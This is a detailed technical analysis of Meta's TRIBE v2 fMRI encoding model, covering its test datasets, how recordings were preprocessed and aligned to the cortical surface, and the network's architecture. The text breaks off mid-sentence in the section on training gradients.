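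The imbalance is probably larger than the hours suggest, because Meta held back part of each dataset to test the model. d'Ascoli and colleagues kept the original division of BoldMoments, in which test clips take up a quarter of the scanning time. They don't say how they divided Wen2017, but if they kept the original division there too, 50 of each volunteer's 86 eight-minute segments went to testing, because each volunteer watched the shorter test film ten times. If they also held back a tenth of the other two datasets, about 380 hours would remain for training, compared with 406 if they had held back a tenth of all four. Courtois NeuroMod's share would then rise to 64%.

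Repeated showings make the smaller datasets less varied than their hours imply. Suppose a volunteer watches the same segment *n* times and the model makes the same prediction *ŷ* each time. The total error splits into two parts:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat{y})^2 = n(\bar{y}-\hat{y})^2+\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\bar{y})^2$$

The second part is the variation between viewings, which no prediction can change. Training on all *n* recordings therefore has the same effect as training on their average, *ȳ*, counted *n* times. Excluding the test material, BoldMoments contains 50 minutes of distinct video and Wen2017 contains 2.4 hours, compared with about 58 hours in Courtois NeuroMod.

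This is also an argument against weighting every person equally. BoldMoments would get 40% of the weight, so much of the network's training would be on the same 50 minutes of clips, which it might start to memorise. Weighting by hours avoids this, but it affects what TRIBE v2 learns as a typical brain. During training, the unseen-subject layer replaces the personal output layers for a random tenth of the examples. If Meta applied no weights, about six in ten of those examples came from the four volunteers in Montreal.

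## The four datasets used for testing

D'Ascoli and colleagues tested TRIBE v2 on 695 people from four other datasets to see whether a model trained mainly on four people in Montreal would work for anyone else. In two of the datasets, people watched films in the scanner, and in the other two they listened to stories.

| Dataset | Material | Task | Scanner | TR | Minutes per person | People per film or story |
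|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database | ten full-length films | watch one film | 1.5 T | 1 s | 112 | 6, 18 or 20 |
| Le Petit Prince | an audiobook in three languages | listen and answer quiz questions | 3 T | 2 s | 97 | 28, 35 or 49 |
| Narratives | spoken stories | listen | 3 T | 1.5 s | 27 | 16 to 82 |
| Human Connectome Project | film clips | watch | 7 T | 1 s | 61 | 176 |

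Each Courtois NeuroMod volunteer supplied about 67 hours of recordings, 36 times as much as a volunteer in the Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database and 147 times as much as one in Narratives.

### Why the test needed many people

An fMRI recording of someone watching a film combines a response shared by nearly all viewers, a personal response, and noise. The personal response might come from a viewer who once lived in the city on the screen and starts thinking about her old flat. Averaging many people's recordings shrinks both the personal responses and the noise, because they differ between viewers, and leaves an estimate of the shared response.

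TRIBE v2's unseen-subject layer predicts a typical person's response, so the group response is the natural comparison. Even a perfect prediction of the typical response would correlate only modestly with a single person's recording. A large group also makes the test depend less on any one volunteer, for whom the model might do badly just because they fell asleep.

Averaging only works across people who saw or heard the same thing, so the number of people per film or story matters more than the size of the dataset. An average over six people contains about 40% of the noise in a single recording, while an average over 176 contains less than 8%.

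In *The “Narratives” fMRI dataset for evaluating models of naturalistic language comprehension*, Nastase, Liu and colleagues (2021) correlated each listener's brain activity during a story with the average activity of the other listeners. In the parts of the cortex that first process sound, the correlation averaged 0.55 on the left and 0.49 on the right. In a large group, this correlation estimates how well a model could do if it made the same prediction for everyone. D'Ascoli and colleagues use a similar comparison to judge TRIBE v2's predictions.

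### Ten films: the Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database

Aliko and colleagues recorded this dataset at University College London because earlier collections of long recordings typically used a single film, and findings from one film may not apply to others. They chose ten successful films from ten genres. Twenty people watched the romance *500 Days of Summer*, 18 watched the documentary *Citizenfour*, and six watched each of the other eight, which include *Back to the Future* and *The Shawshank Redemption*. Aliko and colleagues considered six the minimum for comparing viewers of the same film.

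Multiplying the length of each film by its number of viewers gives a total of 160.6 hours, which matches the figure in Meta's paper, so Meta seems to have used everyone in the dataset. The dataset includes 86 people, but most of the group averages come from only six people each. It is therefore good for testing whether TRIBE v2 works on a variety of films, but less good for estimating a group response precisely.

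The volunteers were right-handed native English speakers aged 18 to 58. None had seen their film before, and most watched one from a genre they knew less well. The scanner operator watched for drowsiness through a camera pointed at the left eye, and used a beep or a few words over the intercom to wake people. Of the 91 people who completed the study, Aliko and colleagues excluded two who turned out to be left-handed, two who had asked several times to leave the scanner, and one whose data were poor.

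The scanner's software could not record for more than an hour at a time, so volunteers usually watched in segments of 40 to 50 minutes. The team placed the breaks in scenes without dialogue or important action. The recording could lose up to a second of brain data at each stop. For the first 29 volunteers, the film resumed where it had paused. A later version of the playback software rewound the film to make up for the loss, though a bug made it skip forward at some breaks for 13 people. Aliko and colleagues logged the delays and shifted the recordings to compensate.

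Meta's paper reports one session per person, which suggests that its researchers used recordings with the segments already joined. If so, some of TRIBE v2's 100-second windows span a break, and the model treats the film as continuous even though the viewer stopped watching for a while. This should matter little because there are only a few breaks in two hours.

The scanner's strength matters more. D'Ascoli and colleagues list it as 3 tesla, but Aliko and colleagues used a 1.5-tesla machine. *Unveiling the functional specialisation of human white matter circuits with naturalistic stimuli*, which reuses the recordings of people watching *500 Days of Summer*, also gives 1.5 tesla. A weaker magnet generally produces a weaker BOLD signal relative to noise, so these recordings are harder to predict than Meta's table implies.

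### One book in three languages: Le Petit Prince

Meta says the methods section of the TRIBE v2 paper presents eight datasets, but the section describes only six. Le Petit Prince and Narratives have no separate description, so readers have to work out from the totals which of their participants Meta included.

For Le Petit Prince, this is easy. Li, Bhattasali and colleagues (2022), in *Le Petit Prince multilingual naturalistic fMRI corpus*, recorded 112 people listening to Antoine de Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince* in their native language. There were 49 English speakers at Cornell University in the United States, 35 Chinese speakers at Jiangsu Normal University in China and 28 French speakers at the NeuroSpin centre in France. The audiobooks last 94, 99 and 97 minutes. Using the exact lengths in seconds, the total listening time is

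$$49 \times 5{,}632 + 35 \times 5{,}954 + 28 \times 5{,}828 = 647{,}542 \text{ seconds} \approx 179.9 \text{ hours}$$

Meta's paper lists 180.2 hours and 1,008 sessions. That is nine sessions for each of the 112 people, which matches the nine parts into which the team had divided the book, so Meta evidently used all the listeners in all three languages.

The speech in the training data is in English, but 63 of the 112 listeners heard French or Chinese, so this test is harder than it looks. When d'Ascoli and colleagues simulated experiments that used French sentences, they first translated the sentences into English. They don't say what they did with the French and Chinese audiobooks. A translated transcript would no longer match the timing of the words that people heard.

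The three languages also limit how many people can be averaged together. The largest group that heard the same recording has 49. Li and colleagues warn against pooling all 112 people, because the same words come at different moments in each version. Researchers who reuse the data tend to keep the languages apart. For example, *Left-Right Asymmetry in Predicting Brain Activity From LLMs’ Representations* constructs a separate average listener for English, French and Chinese.

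There is good evidence that the volunteers paid attention. After each part of the book, they answered four multiple-choice questions, such as why the little prince was difficult to talk to. English speakers got 89.5% right and Chinese speakers 86.4%. The French team wrote the answers on paper and later couldn't find them, but the experimenters didn't remember anyone doing unusually badly. French rules limit volunteers to an hour and a half in the scanner, so the French speakers took a break of one to two hours partway through.

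All three sites used 3-tesla scanners that recorded each brain image at three slightly different delays. The BOLD signal changes with the delay in a characteristic way, unlike many disturbances, which helps software separate them. Li and colleagues found a clearer signal in all three groups after removing disturbances this way.

The book's narrator keeps referring to his drawings, so the English and Chinese speakers saw some of them while listening to the first chapter. The drawings appeared for 50 seconds in total, less than 1% of the recording time. Meta's paper lists only sound and text for this dataset, so TRIBE v2 presumably did not receive the drawings.

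### Short stories: Narratives

Two laboratories at Princeton University recorded the Narratives collection in separate studies between 2011 and 2018. Its 27 stories last from about three minutes to 56 minutes. Several come from *The Moth*, the storytelling event whose podcast also supplied most of Lebel2023, so TRIBE v2's training data included similar stories. Others include a science-fiction radio play from 1956, a story read by the writer Neil Gaiman, and a recording of someone in a scanner recalling an episode of *Sherlock*.

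The volunteers, aged 18 to 53, were all fluent in English, though it was not everyone's first language. The researchers told them to pay attention to the story, lie still and keep their eyes open. Time in the scanner varied widely. Someone who heard only "Pie Man" listened for about seven minutes, while "The 21st Year" lasts almost an hour.

Because each study had its own purpose, people sometimes heard the same story with different background knowledge. Before hearing "Pretty Mouth and Green My Eyes", adapted from a J. D. Salinger story, half of the 40 listeners read that the main character was having an affair. The other half read that the character's friend was being paranoid. TRIBE v2 receives the same sound and transcript for both groups, so it can't predict any difference in their responses that comes from what they believed.

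The released collection has 345 people and 891 scans, but Meta's paper lists 321 people and 678 sessions. D'Ascoli and colleagues don't explain why 24 people are missing. Poor recordings can't be the whole reason. Nastase and colleagues recommend leaving out 27 scans in which activity in the auditory cortex did not follow that of other listeners, but those scans come from only 19 people.

Two other sets of scans are awkward for testing a model like TRIBE v2:

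- **"Schema"** consists of eight stories of about three minutes, based on scenes from films and television. Thirty-one people heard them in four scans each. Film clips played in the same scans, so researchers have to cut the stories out.
- **The scrambled versions of "It's Not the Fall That Gets You"** contain the story's sentences in the wrong order. Nastase and colleagues advise against using these 47 scans to study how people follow a narrative.

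Leaving out both sets and the poor recordings fits Meta's figures remarkably well:

| | Expected after these exclusions | Meta's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | about 680 | 678 |
| Hours of fMRI | 146.7 | 146.6 |
| Hours of audio | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The missing people would then mostly be those who took part only in "Schema". This calculation assumes that 47 people heard each of the four stories recorded in 2018, but the Narratives paper gives both 47 and 40. If the number was 40, keeping the poor recordings gives the best match, with 677 scans and 146.1 hours. Either way, Meta's researchers very probably left out "Schema" and the scrambled stories, but it is less certain that they removed the poor recordings.

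Removing the poor recordings would make the listeners look slightly more alike, because one criterion for a poor recording is that it correlates weakly with the rest of the group. This affects at most about one scan in 28, so it is unlikely to change Meta's results much.

### Film clips at 7 tesla: the Human Connectome Project

The Human Connectome Project recruited about 1,200 young adults in Missouri to study how the brain is connected. Of these, 184 also went to the University of Minnesota for scans in a 7-tesla machine, and 176 completed all four film scans, according to *A conserved node degree-based backbone and flexible hub organization of brain connectome*. They were 22 to 35 years old. Many were related. *Stimulus Selection Influences Prediction of Individual Phenotypes in Naturalistic Conditions* reports that its 178 participants came from only 90 families. Relatives tend to have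 similar brains, so this group is less varied than 176 unrelated people would be.

The stronger magnet allows finer images. *A function-based mapping of sensory integration along the cortical hierarchy* reports voxels 1.6 mm wide, with one-eighth the volume of those in the Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database. D'Ascoli and colleagues chose the dataset for its many participants and high signal-to-noise ratio.

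They describe the material as "a full movie", but the volunteers watched a series of clips from independent and Hollywood films, according to the Human Connectome Project's *HCP 7T Imaging Protocol Overview*. The clips last between 1 and 4.3 minutes, according to *Vicarious body maps bridge vision and touch in the human brain*, with 20 seconds of silence between them while the screen shows only "REST". This dataset can therefore test responses to a scene, but not to a plot that develops over two hours.

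The pauses could also make the test easier. When the picture and sound stop, activity in the visual and auditory cortex changes sharply, and a model can predict the change just by detecting that nothing is playing. Meta's total of 61 minutes per person seems to include the pauses. *A conserved node degree-based backbone and flexible hub organization of brain connectome* leaves the pauses out of its main analyses, but d'Ascoli and colleagues don't say whether they removed them before calculating their scores.

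D'Ascoli and colleagues also credit the dataset with the most repetitions of each stimulus, which is true only if every viewer counts as a repetition. Each person saw the main clips once. Only an 83-second sequence at the end of all four videos was repeated, and its four showings add up to about five and a half minutes of the hour. The dataset's advantage is that 176 people watched the same clips, more than twice as many as heard any story in Narratives.

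Not all participants in the Human Connectome Project's movie-watching scans saw the same videos. *HCP-YA 7T Movie watching task clip info timing versions* lists 147 people who watched one version, while the rest watched a second. Anyone who averages the whole group has to check that the same scenes line up.

Meta's description of this dataset gives 167 participants, which may refer to a subset rather than being a typo. *A function-based mapping of sensory integration along the cortical hierarchy* also uses 167 people from this project, those who completed all the film scans and all the scans at rest. But Meta's table lists 704 sessions, exactly four for each of 176 people, which suggests that the test used all 176 people.

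The two film datasets differ in almost everything that affects a score. The Human Connectome Project was recorded with the strongest magnet and has the largest group of people who saw the same material, while the Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database was recorded with the weakest magnet and has the smallest groups. A higher score on the first therefore wouldn't mean that TRIBE v2 handles short clips better than full-length films.

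## Making recordings from different laboratories compatible

One network can learn from four laboratories' scans only if every recording has the same brain locations in the same order, with one value per second for each location on a common scale. In one Lebel2023 recording, a volunteer lies in the scanner for 12 minutes while a story plays. After software aligns the scans to a standard brain, the recording consists of 363 images taken two seconds apart. Each image is a grid of 57 × 65 × 56 voxels, or about 207,000 values, many of them outside the brain. The network instead trains on a table of 20,484 cortical vertices by about 725 seconds.

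### Why Meta didn't process every dataset the same way

Raw fMRI images need a lot of correction before researchers can compare them. Software has to compensate for the volunteer's head movements and then stretch each brain image to fit a template, a standard brain with its own coordinate system. This stretching is called registration.

Ideally, d'Ascoli and colleagues would have run all eight datasets through the same version of fMRIPrep, a widely used program for these corrections. This wasn't feasible because some datasets lacked metadata and some didn't follow the Brain Imaging Data Structure, the convention fMRIPrep requires for naming and organising files.

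Meta's code for loading Wen2017 sets the TR to two seconds by hand, with a comment not to rely on the file header. According to another comment, some of the test files follow a different naming convention. The code also skips a corrupted story scan in Lebel2023 and five segments of *Friends*. *NeuralSet* (2026), which introduces the software package Meta used to load the recordings, describes fragmented tools as a bottleneck for the field, since most handle only one type of recording and suit small datasets.

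Meta therefore ran fMRIPrep only on Lebel2023 and took the other datasets as their creators had registered them, in three different templates:

| Dataset | Who registered the scans | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Courtois NeuroMod | its creators | MNI152NLin2009cAsym |
| Lebel2023 | Meta | MNI152NLin2009cAsym |
| BoldMoments | its creators | MNI152NLin2009cAsym |
| Wen2017 | its creators | MNI152NLin6Asym |
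| Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database | its creators | Colin27 |
| Le Petit Prince | its creators | Colin27 |
| Narratives | its creators | MNI152NLin2009cAsym |
| Human Connectome Project | its creators | MNI152NLin6Asym |

The paper doesn't give the templates for Le Petit Prince and Narratives, but a list in the code does. The two MNI templates are different averages of the same 152 people's brains, while Colin27 comes from 27 scans of one man. The same coordinates can refer to places a few millimetres apart in different templates, which is enough to miss the cortex.

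The laboratories also chose how to correct for head movement and other disturbances, and Meta couldn't undo those corrections. If TRIBE v2 predicts one dataset better than another, differences in these corrections may be partly responsible.

### From voxels to the cortical surface

The fsaverage brain has an outer surface, where the cortex meets the fluid around it, and an inner surface, where it meets the white matter. D'Ascoli and colleagues calculated where both surfaces lie in each template. For each vertex, they averaged the signal within 3 mm of the point halfway between the two surfaces. This turns each image of our Lebel2023 volunteer into 20,484 numbers.

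A more careful method would trace each volunteer's own cortex from an anatomical scan and match its folds to those of fsaverage. Meta's method takes much less processing, but it relies on the template registration to line up the folds, which vary a lot between people. A point in the middle of the template's cortex may land in a volunteer's white matter or on the opposite bank of a groove, where the cortex can have a different function.

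Averaging over a ball makes these errors less harmful, at the price of some blurring. The cortex is about 2.5 mm thick on average, so a ball 6 mm across sticks out on both sides. If the cortex were a flat sheet with half-thickness *a* = 1.25 mm, the share of a ball of radius *r* = 3 mm inside it would be

$$\frac{3}{2}\cdot\frac{a}{r}-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a}{r}\right)^3 \approx 0.59$$

About 40% of the ball would then contain white matter, fluid or the cortex of a neighbouring fold.

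The ball has a volume of 113 cubic millimetres, equal to about 28 voxels in the Human Connectome Project, seven in BoldMoments and fewer than three in Wen2017. Averaging therefore discards most of the fine detail that the 7-tesla scanner captured.

The software can also smooth, or blur, the images before projecting them to the surface. Meta's *neuralset.extractors.neuro.FmriExtractor*, the documentation for the component that prepares the scans, gives the order as smoothing, projection to the surface and then cleaning of the signal, with each step optional. The released model's settings leave out the smoothing.

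Meta may have mishandled the templates. The paper describes a separate set of surface coordinates for each template, but a copy of Meta's code always loads the coordinates for MNI152NLin2009cAsym. If Meta used this version of the code, it sampled Wen2017 and three of the four test datasets at slightly wrong locations. The 3 mm ball would partly compensate for the error.

### The deeper regions

The surface mesh covers only the cortex, so d'Ascoli and colleagues located the structures beneath it with the Harvard-Oxford atlas, which maps them in MNI coordinates. They kept the 8,802 voxels in eight regions: the hippocampus, amygdala, thalamus, caudate, putamen, pallidum, accumbens and lateral ventricles. The voxels are 2 mm wide, so together they occupy about 70 cubic centimetres. Neither the cortical nor the subcortical outputs include the cerebellum or brainstem.

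The lateral ventricles are an odd choice because they are fluid-filled cavities with no neurons, and researchers often use their signal to measure noise. Yet the paper reports that text and sound both help predict the signal in parts of the ventricles, and gives this as an example of how the brain combines the senses.

Other explanations are more likely. The caudate and the thalamus border the ventricles, so a registration error of a voxel or two would mix their signal with the fluid's. A tense scene may also change people's breathing or heart rate, which affects the signal throughout the brain.

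Changes in breathing and heart rate could also raise the model's scores in the real structures, so the ventricles, which are filled with fluid, would be a useful control. If TRIBE v2 predicted the signal in the amygdala no better than in the ventricles, its amygdala score would be weak evidence that it had captured any neural activity. This comparison matters because the scores in these eight regions are fairly uniform and two to three times lower than in the cortex.

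### Putting every signal on the same scale

The numbers from an fMRI scanner have no natural unit. They depend on the machine, its settings and how far a piece of tissue lies from the receiver coil. D'Ascoli and colleagues therefore z-scored the signal at each vertex separately for each session:

$$z_t = \frac{x_t-\bar{x}}{s}$$

Here *x*ₜ is the signal at time *t*, and *x̄* and *s* are its average and standard deviation over the session. A session in this sense is one recording, usually 7 to 15 minutes long.

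Suppose one vertex has an average of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 8, and another has an average of 600 and a standard deviation of 3. Readings of 1,012 at the first and 604.5 at the second both become 1.5.

Without z-scoring, differences between recordings could obscure the responses to the stimulus. The encoding score pools all of a person's test recordings before calculating the correlation, so a recording with a higher baseline would look like a long burst of activity. The model learns by minimising squared errors, so z-scoring also stops the vertices with the largest raw values from dominating training.

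However, z-scoring also removes real differences in response strength. A vertex that responds strongly to a film and one whose signal is almost all noise both end up with a standard deviation of 1. TRIBE v2's predictions are on the same scale, so a higher predicted value in the visual cortex than in the frontal lobe doesn't mean that the visual cortex has the larger change in blood oxygen.

### Slow drift in the scanner signal

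An fMRI signal can drift up or down over several minutes, for example because the hardware warms up or the volunteer's head slowly sinks into the cushion. When d'Ascoli and colleagues left this drift uncorrected in Wen2017 and Lebel2023, it raised TRIBE v2's scores in parts of the brain that are otherwise hard to predict.

TRIBE v2 receives only the stimulus, so it can predict drift only if the stimulus contains clues to how long the recording has been running. The paper attributes the problem to the model's long window of 100 seconds but doesn't explain the mechanism. One possible clue is the amount of preceding text. The language model processes each word together with up to 1,024 earlier words, or about seven minutes of speech at 150 words per minute. Near the start of a story there are few earlier words, and the embeddings may reflect this. A long window is also more likely to include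 the silence before or after a story. If the signal drifts in the same direction in most recordings, such clues are enough to predict it.

Even a small drift can have a large effect on the score. Suppose that the measured signal *m* is the sum of a drift *d* and brain activity unrelated to it. A model that predicts the drift perfectly, and nothing else, achieves a correlation of

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(d)}{\operatorname{Var}(m)}}$$

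If drift makes up 4% of the variance, a model that predicts the drift perfectly but has learned nothing about the brain would score an *r* of 0.2, about as high as the best models scored on unfamiliar films in 2025.

The remedy is detrending, which fits a straight line to the signal at each vertex over the session and subtracts it. D'Ascoli and colleagues report that this lowered the scores significantly, though they don't give the size of the drop. They kept it because the lower scores better reflect how useful the model is in practice. TRIBE v1 did not use detrending, which is another reason not to compare the two versions' scores directly.

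Subtracting a straight line doesn't remove every kind of drift. If the signal rises for four minutes and falls back over the next four, the best-fitting line is flat and the drift remains. Many researchers also filter out fluctuations that take longer than about two minutes, but the released model's settings include no such filter. Detrending is weakest for the Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database, where each session is a whole film and a single line is fitted to almost two hours of signal. This matters less if the dataset's creators had already removed the drift.

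Detrending can also remove real brain activity. If a region becomes steadily more active as a story builds towards its climax, detrending removes the increase because it looks just like drift.

Meta probably detrended each recording before z-scoring it. The paper mentions z-scoring first, but the function that Meta used for cleaning, from the nilearn software library, removes the trend first. The order matters because detrending after z-scoring would reduce the standard deviation of recordings with a lot of drift, so they would count for less in training. If drift accounted for half the variance of a recording, its standard deviation would fall from 1 to 0.71.

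### One value per second

The eight datasets have TRs between one and two seconds, and the network needs a common rate. D'Ascoli and colleagues chose one value per second and filled the gaps by linear interpolation, which draws a straight line between neighbouring scans. For a time *t* between scans at times *t*ₖ and *t*ₖ₊₁, the value is

$$x(t) = x_k + \frac{t-t_k}{t_{k+1}-t_k}\,(x_{k+1}-x_k)$$

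With a TR of two seconds, every new value lies exactly halfway between two scans, so it is simply their average:

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 0.2 | | 1.0 | | 0.6 | | −0.4 |
| After resampling | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.4 |

Interpolation has turned four measurements into seven values, but the three new ones add no information because they are calculated from the original four. If the true signal had peaked at 1.3 in the third second, the table would still show 0.8. These errors should usually be small because the BOLD signal changes slowly.

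Resampling to one value per second makes the training data look larger, because it turns the roughly 990,000 images scanned over 451.6 hours into about 1.63 million time points. It also makes the noise uneven. If the noise in successive scans is independent, the average of two scans has half the noise variance of a single scan, so in Lebel2023 and Wen2017, less noisy averages alternate with the original measurements.

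Treating all these values as independent would make a correlation seem more reliable than it is. Even the original scans aren't independent, because the BOLD signal fades slowly. When d'Ascoli and colleagues tested which parts of the brain TRIBE v2 predicts better than chance, they avoided the problem by keeping only one time point per minute.

### The five-second shift

The last step aligns the scans with the stimulus in time. In Lebel2023, the scanner started ten seconds before each story, so Meta's code delays the story's words and sound by ten seconds. For all datasets, d'Ascoli and colleagues then applied the five-second shift that allows for the slow blood response. To predict seconds 0 to 100 of a recording, the model receives the stimulus from second −5 to second 95.

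The response to a stimulus can take up to 20 seconds to fade, but the model's input begins only five seconds before the first scan in each window. Scans from roughly the first 15 seconds may therefore still contain responses to stimuli that came before the input began.

Five seconds is also only typical, and the actual delay differs between people and brain regions. The network can partly correct for this because it combines information from the whole window. When d'Ascoli and colleagues gave it short sentences, the predicted response began after about three seconds in the area that first processes sound and then spread to the rest of the language network.

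The TRIBE v2 paper also reports that the predicted response to a briefly flashed picture peaks after five seconds, as expected. This is weaker evidence that the model has learned the timing of the blood response, because the five-second delay is built into its training data.

Meta explains in the instructions for the released model that the predictions are already shifted five seconds earlier. The prediction for second 30 of a film is therefore the response to what happens at second 30, which a scanner would record at around second 35.

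### Same anatomy, different function

All these steps align the anatomy of different brains but not their functions. A patch of cortex that responds to faces might be a centimetre further forward in one person than in another, so the same vertex would respond to faces in the first person and to something else in the second, however accurate the registration.

If a vertex follows one signal in Anna and an unrelated signal of equal strength in Ben, the best single prediction for both is the average of the two signals. Even without noise, that average correlates with each signal at only 0.71. If the vertex followed an unrelated signal in each of *n* people, the correlation would fall to 1/√*n*, or 0.2 for 25 people. Real brains have far more in common than this, so the actual loss is smaller. But d'Ascoli and colleagues found differences among the four Courtois NeuroMod volunteers in where the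 brain responds to pictures, sound and text.

Hyperalignment, a method from 2011, addresses this problem by matching brains by their responses. For each person *s*, the recordings form a table *X*ₛ with one row per moment and one column per brain location. The method looks for a rotation *R*ₛ that mixes each person's columns so that everyone's table resembles a common one, *G*:

$$\min_{R_1,\dots,R_n,\,G}\;\sum_{s=1}^{n}\lVert X_sR_s-G\rVert^2$$

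If Anna's face patch is a centimetre further forward than Ben's, the rotations can assign both patches to the same column of *G*.

As d'Ascoli and colleagues point out, hyperalignment needs shared stimuli, because each row must represent the same moment of the same film or story for everyone. It could align the four people who watched *Friends* with each other, or the eight who listened to stories. It couldn't align one group with the other, because the two groups have no film or story in common.

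TRIBE v2 relies instead on its personal output layers, which can learn where each function lies in each training participant's brain. The unseen-subject layer can't adjust to individuals in this way. The group averages used to test it don't account for these individual differences either, because Meta aligned those brains by anatomy too. A close match between the layer's predictions and the group averages therefore doesn't show that the model can locate a small functional area in any particular person.

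### How detailed the predictions are

At launch, Meta advertised a 70-fold gain in resolution, alongside a figure of 70,000 voxels. The two claims are consistent, since TRIBE v1 predicted 1,000 parcels. But the paper describes only 20,484 cortical vertices and 8,802 deeper voxels, or 29,286 locations in total, which is 42% of 70,000.

A single network may not make the predictions for all of these locations. D'Ascoli and colleagues write that the outputs are either the cortical vertices or the deeper voxels, which suggests that they trained a separate model for each. The released model's settings include only the cortex, and Meta says its predictions cover about 20,000 vertices.

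The 70,000 might be the number of voxels in the scans before Meta transferred them to the surface, or it might refer to a version of the model that Meta didn't release. It is too small for a finer mesh from the same family, since the next one up, fsaverage6, has 81,924 vertices.

The model can also show less detail than you would expect from its number of outputs. If each half of the cortex has an area of about 1,000 square centimetres, neighbouring vertices are roughly 3 mm apart. Meta averaged the signal within 3 mm of each vertex, so the regions averaged for two neighbours share about 30% of their volume. The two vertices would have similar values even if the cortex beneath them behaved quite differently.

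Researchers who fit a separate encoding model to each person can work at a finer scale, because they often predict every voxel in the scan and don't have to align anyone's brain to a template.

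## How one network learns from 25 brains

TRIBE v2 can learn from both the *Friends* viewers in Montreal and the story listeners in Texas, even though the two groups have no film or story in common. It converts every stimulus into the same kinds of embeddings, processes them in a shared network, and ends with a separate output layer for each person.

As d'Ascoli and colleagues describe, TRIBE v1 combined text, sound and video embeddings in a shared network. Its four volunteers had all watched the same films and episodes, while TRIBE v2 extends the design to 25 people in four separate studies.

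### Turning every stimulus into the same kind of numbers

Three AI models describe the stimulus twice a second:

| Input | AI model | What one embedding covers | Numbers per half-second | After compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Llama 3.2 | a word and up to 1,024 words before it | 6,144 | 384 |
| Soundtrack | Wav2Vec-BERT 2.0 | a chunk of up to 60 seconds | 2,048 | 384 |
| Video | V-JEPA 2 | 64 frames from the last four seconds | 2,816 | 384 |

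All three are frozen, so their weights, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, stay the same while TRIBE v2 trains. Their representations of language, sound and video come entirely from earlier training, and TRIBE v2 uses the brain scans only to learn how those representations relate to brain activity.

Similar content tends to get similar embeddings, which makes it possible to pool the recordings. If someone in a *Moth* story complains about her father and a *Friends* character complains about his, Llama 3.2 produces similar numbers for the two passages. What the network learns from one volunteer's response to the first passage can then improve its prediction of another volunteer's response to the second.

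Llama 3.2 is a language model with about three billion weights. Its embedding of a word depends on the context, so "bank" gets a different embedding in a story about a robbery than in one about fishing. If two words fall within the same half-second, Meta's software adds their embeddings.

V-JEPA 2 divides the picture into small patches and produces an embedding for each. D'Ascoli and colleagues average over all the patches to keep the data manageable, which removes most of the information about where things are on the screen. They expect this to worsen predictions for the early visual cortex, which is sensitive to position.

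Each of the three AI models is a stack of layers, and every layer produces an embedding. The released version of TRIBE v2 uses only the upper half of each stack. Meta divides these layers into two groups and averages each group separately. For Llama 3.2, this gives 2 × 3,072 = 6,144 numbers. According to the paper, grouping the layers preserves both simple and abstract information. Leaving out the lower half makes it harder to preserve the simple information, because early layers tend to represent simpler features, such as edges in a picture.

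Together, the three models produce 11,008 numbers for each half-second. TRIBE v2 compresses each model's output to 384 numbers by taking weighted sums, then joins the results into one list of 3 × 384 = 1,152 numbers. Training on the brain scans adjusts the weights in these sums but leaves the three models unchanged.

Producing the embeddings took 24 hours on 128 graphics processors (GPUs), while training TRIBE v2 took about a day on one. Meta only had to produce each episode's embeddings once, because they are the same for every viewer.

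### The shared transformer

The compressed embeddings go into a transformer, the type of network that most language models use. It receives 100 seconds at a time, or 200 steps of 1,152 numbers each, and processes them in eight layers. Each layer updates every step with information from the others. To decide how much step *j* contributes to step *i*, the layer calculates an attention weight:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m=1}^{200}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

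Here *q*ᵢ and *k*ⱼ are lists of *d* numbers that the layer computes from steps *i* and *j*. A closer match between them gives a larger weight, and the weights for each step *i* add up to 1. Each layer does this eight times in parallel with different lists to combine several kinds of information at once. The model also adds a learned list of numbers for each position in the window, so it can distinguish early steps from late ones.

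The attention weights depend on the content, so the network can use different parts of the window for different predictions. It could draw on the set-up 20 seconds earlier to predict the brain's response to a punchline, while the last few seconds might be enough for a sudden noise.

The network can also use later parts of the film, such as dialogue from second 90 when it makes its prediction for second 40. The sound embeddings contain some information about the future too. A viewer's brain doesn't have this information, so an accurate prediction doesn't mean that the network processes a film the way a viewer does.

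### A separate output layer for each person

In the released model, a further layer expands the transformer's 1,152 numbers per step to 2,048. After averaging each pair of half-second steps, the model has a list *h*ₜ of 2,048 numbers for every second *t*. The prediction for person *s* is

$$\hat{y}_{s,t}=W_s\,h_t+b_s$$

where *ŷ* is a list of 20,484 values, one for each point on the cortex. *W*ₛ is that person's table of weights, with 20,484 rows and 2,048 columns, and *b*ₛ contains one constant for each point. D'Ascoli and colleagues call the full set of these output layers the subject block.

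In the released model, *h*ₜ is the same for everyone watching the same film, and only *W*ₛ and *b*ₛ differ between people. If Anna's face-sensitive patch lies a centimetre further forward than Ben's, her output layer can give the face-related numbers in *h*ₜ more weight at vertices further forward.

Differences in timing are harder for the output layers to handle. If Ben's blood response is a second slower than Anna's, his output layer can't delay the prediction, because it works on one second at a time. It can compensate only if *h*ₜ contains both earlier and later versions of the same signal. The output layers also can't represent lapses of attention, since they never change during a recording.

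*A Parameter-efficient Multi-subject Model for Predicting fMRI Activity* (2023) describes a model that makes a shared prediction for everyone and adds a correction for each person, which takes only about two million weights. Without the correction, the model predicts the group average. In TRIBE v2, by contrast, each person's output layer has 42 million weights and starts from random numbers, so it has to learn even what all brains have in common from that person's scans alone.

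The shorter recordings contain few scans for each weight the model fits. A BoldMoments volunteer's 16,660 seconds of training data come from about 9,500 actual scans. The model fits 2,048 weights to these scans for each point on the cortex, which leaves fewer than five scans per weight. Traditional encoding models usually penalize large weights to limit overfitting, but d'Ascoli and colleagues use no such penalty.

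### Two windows, one set of shared weights

Training consists of many small corrections. For a single window of *T* = 100 seconds and *V* = 20,484 vertices, the squared error is

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{TV}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert y_{s,t}-\hat{y}_{s,t}\rVert^2$$

The training software calculates how the error would change with each weight, a quantity called the gradient, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. For the output layers, the gradients are

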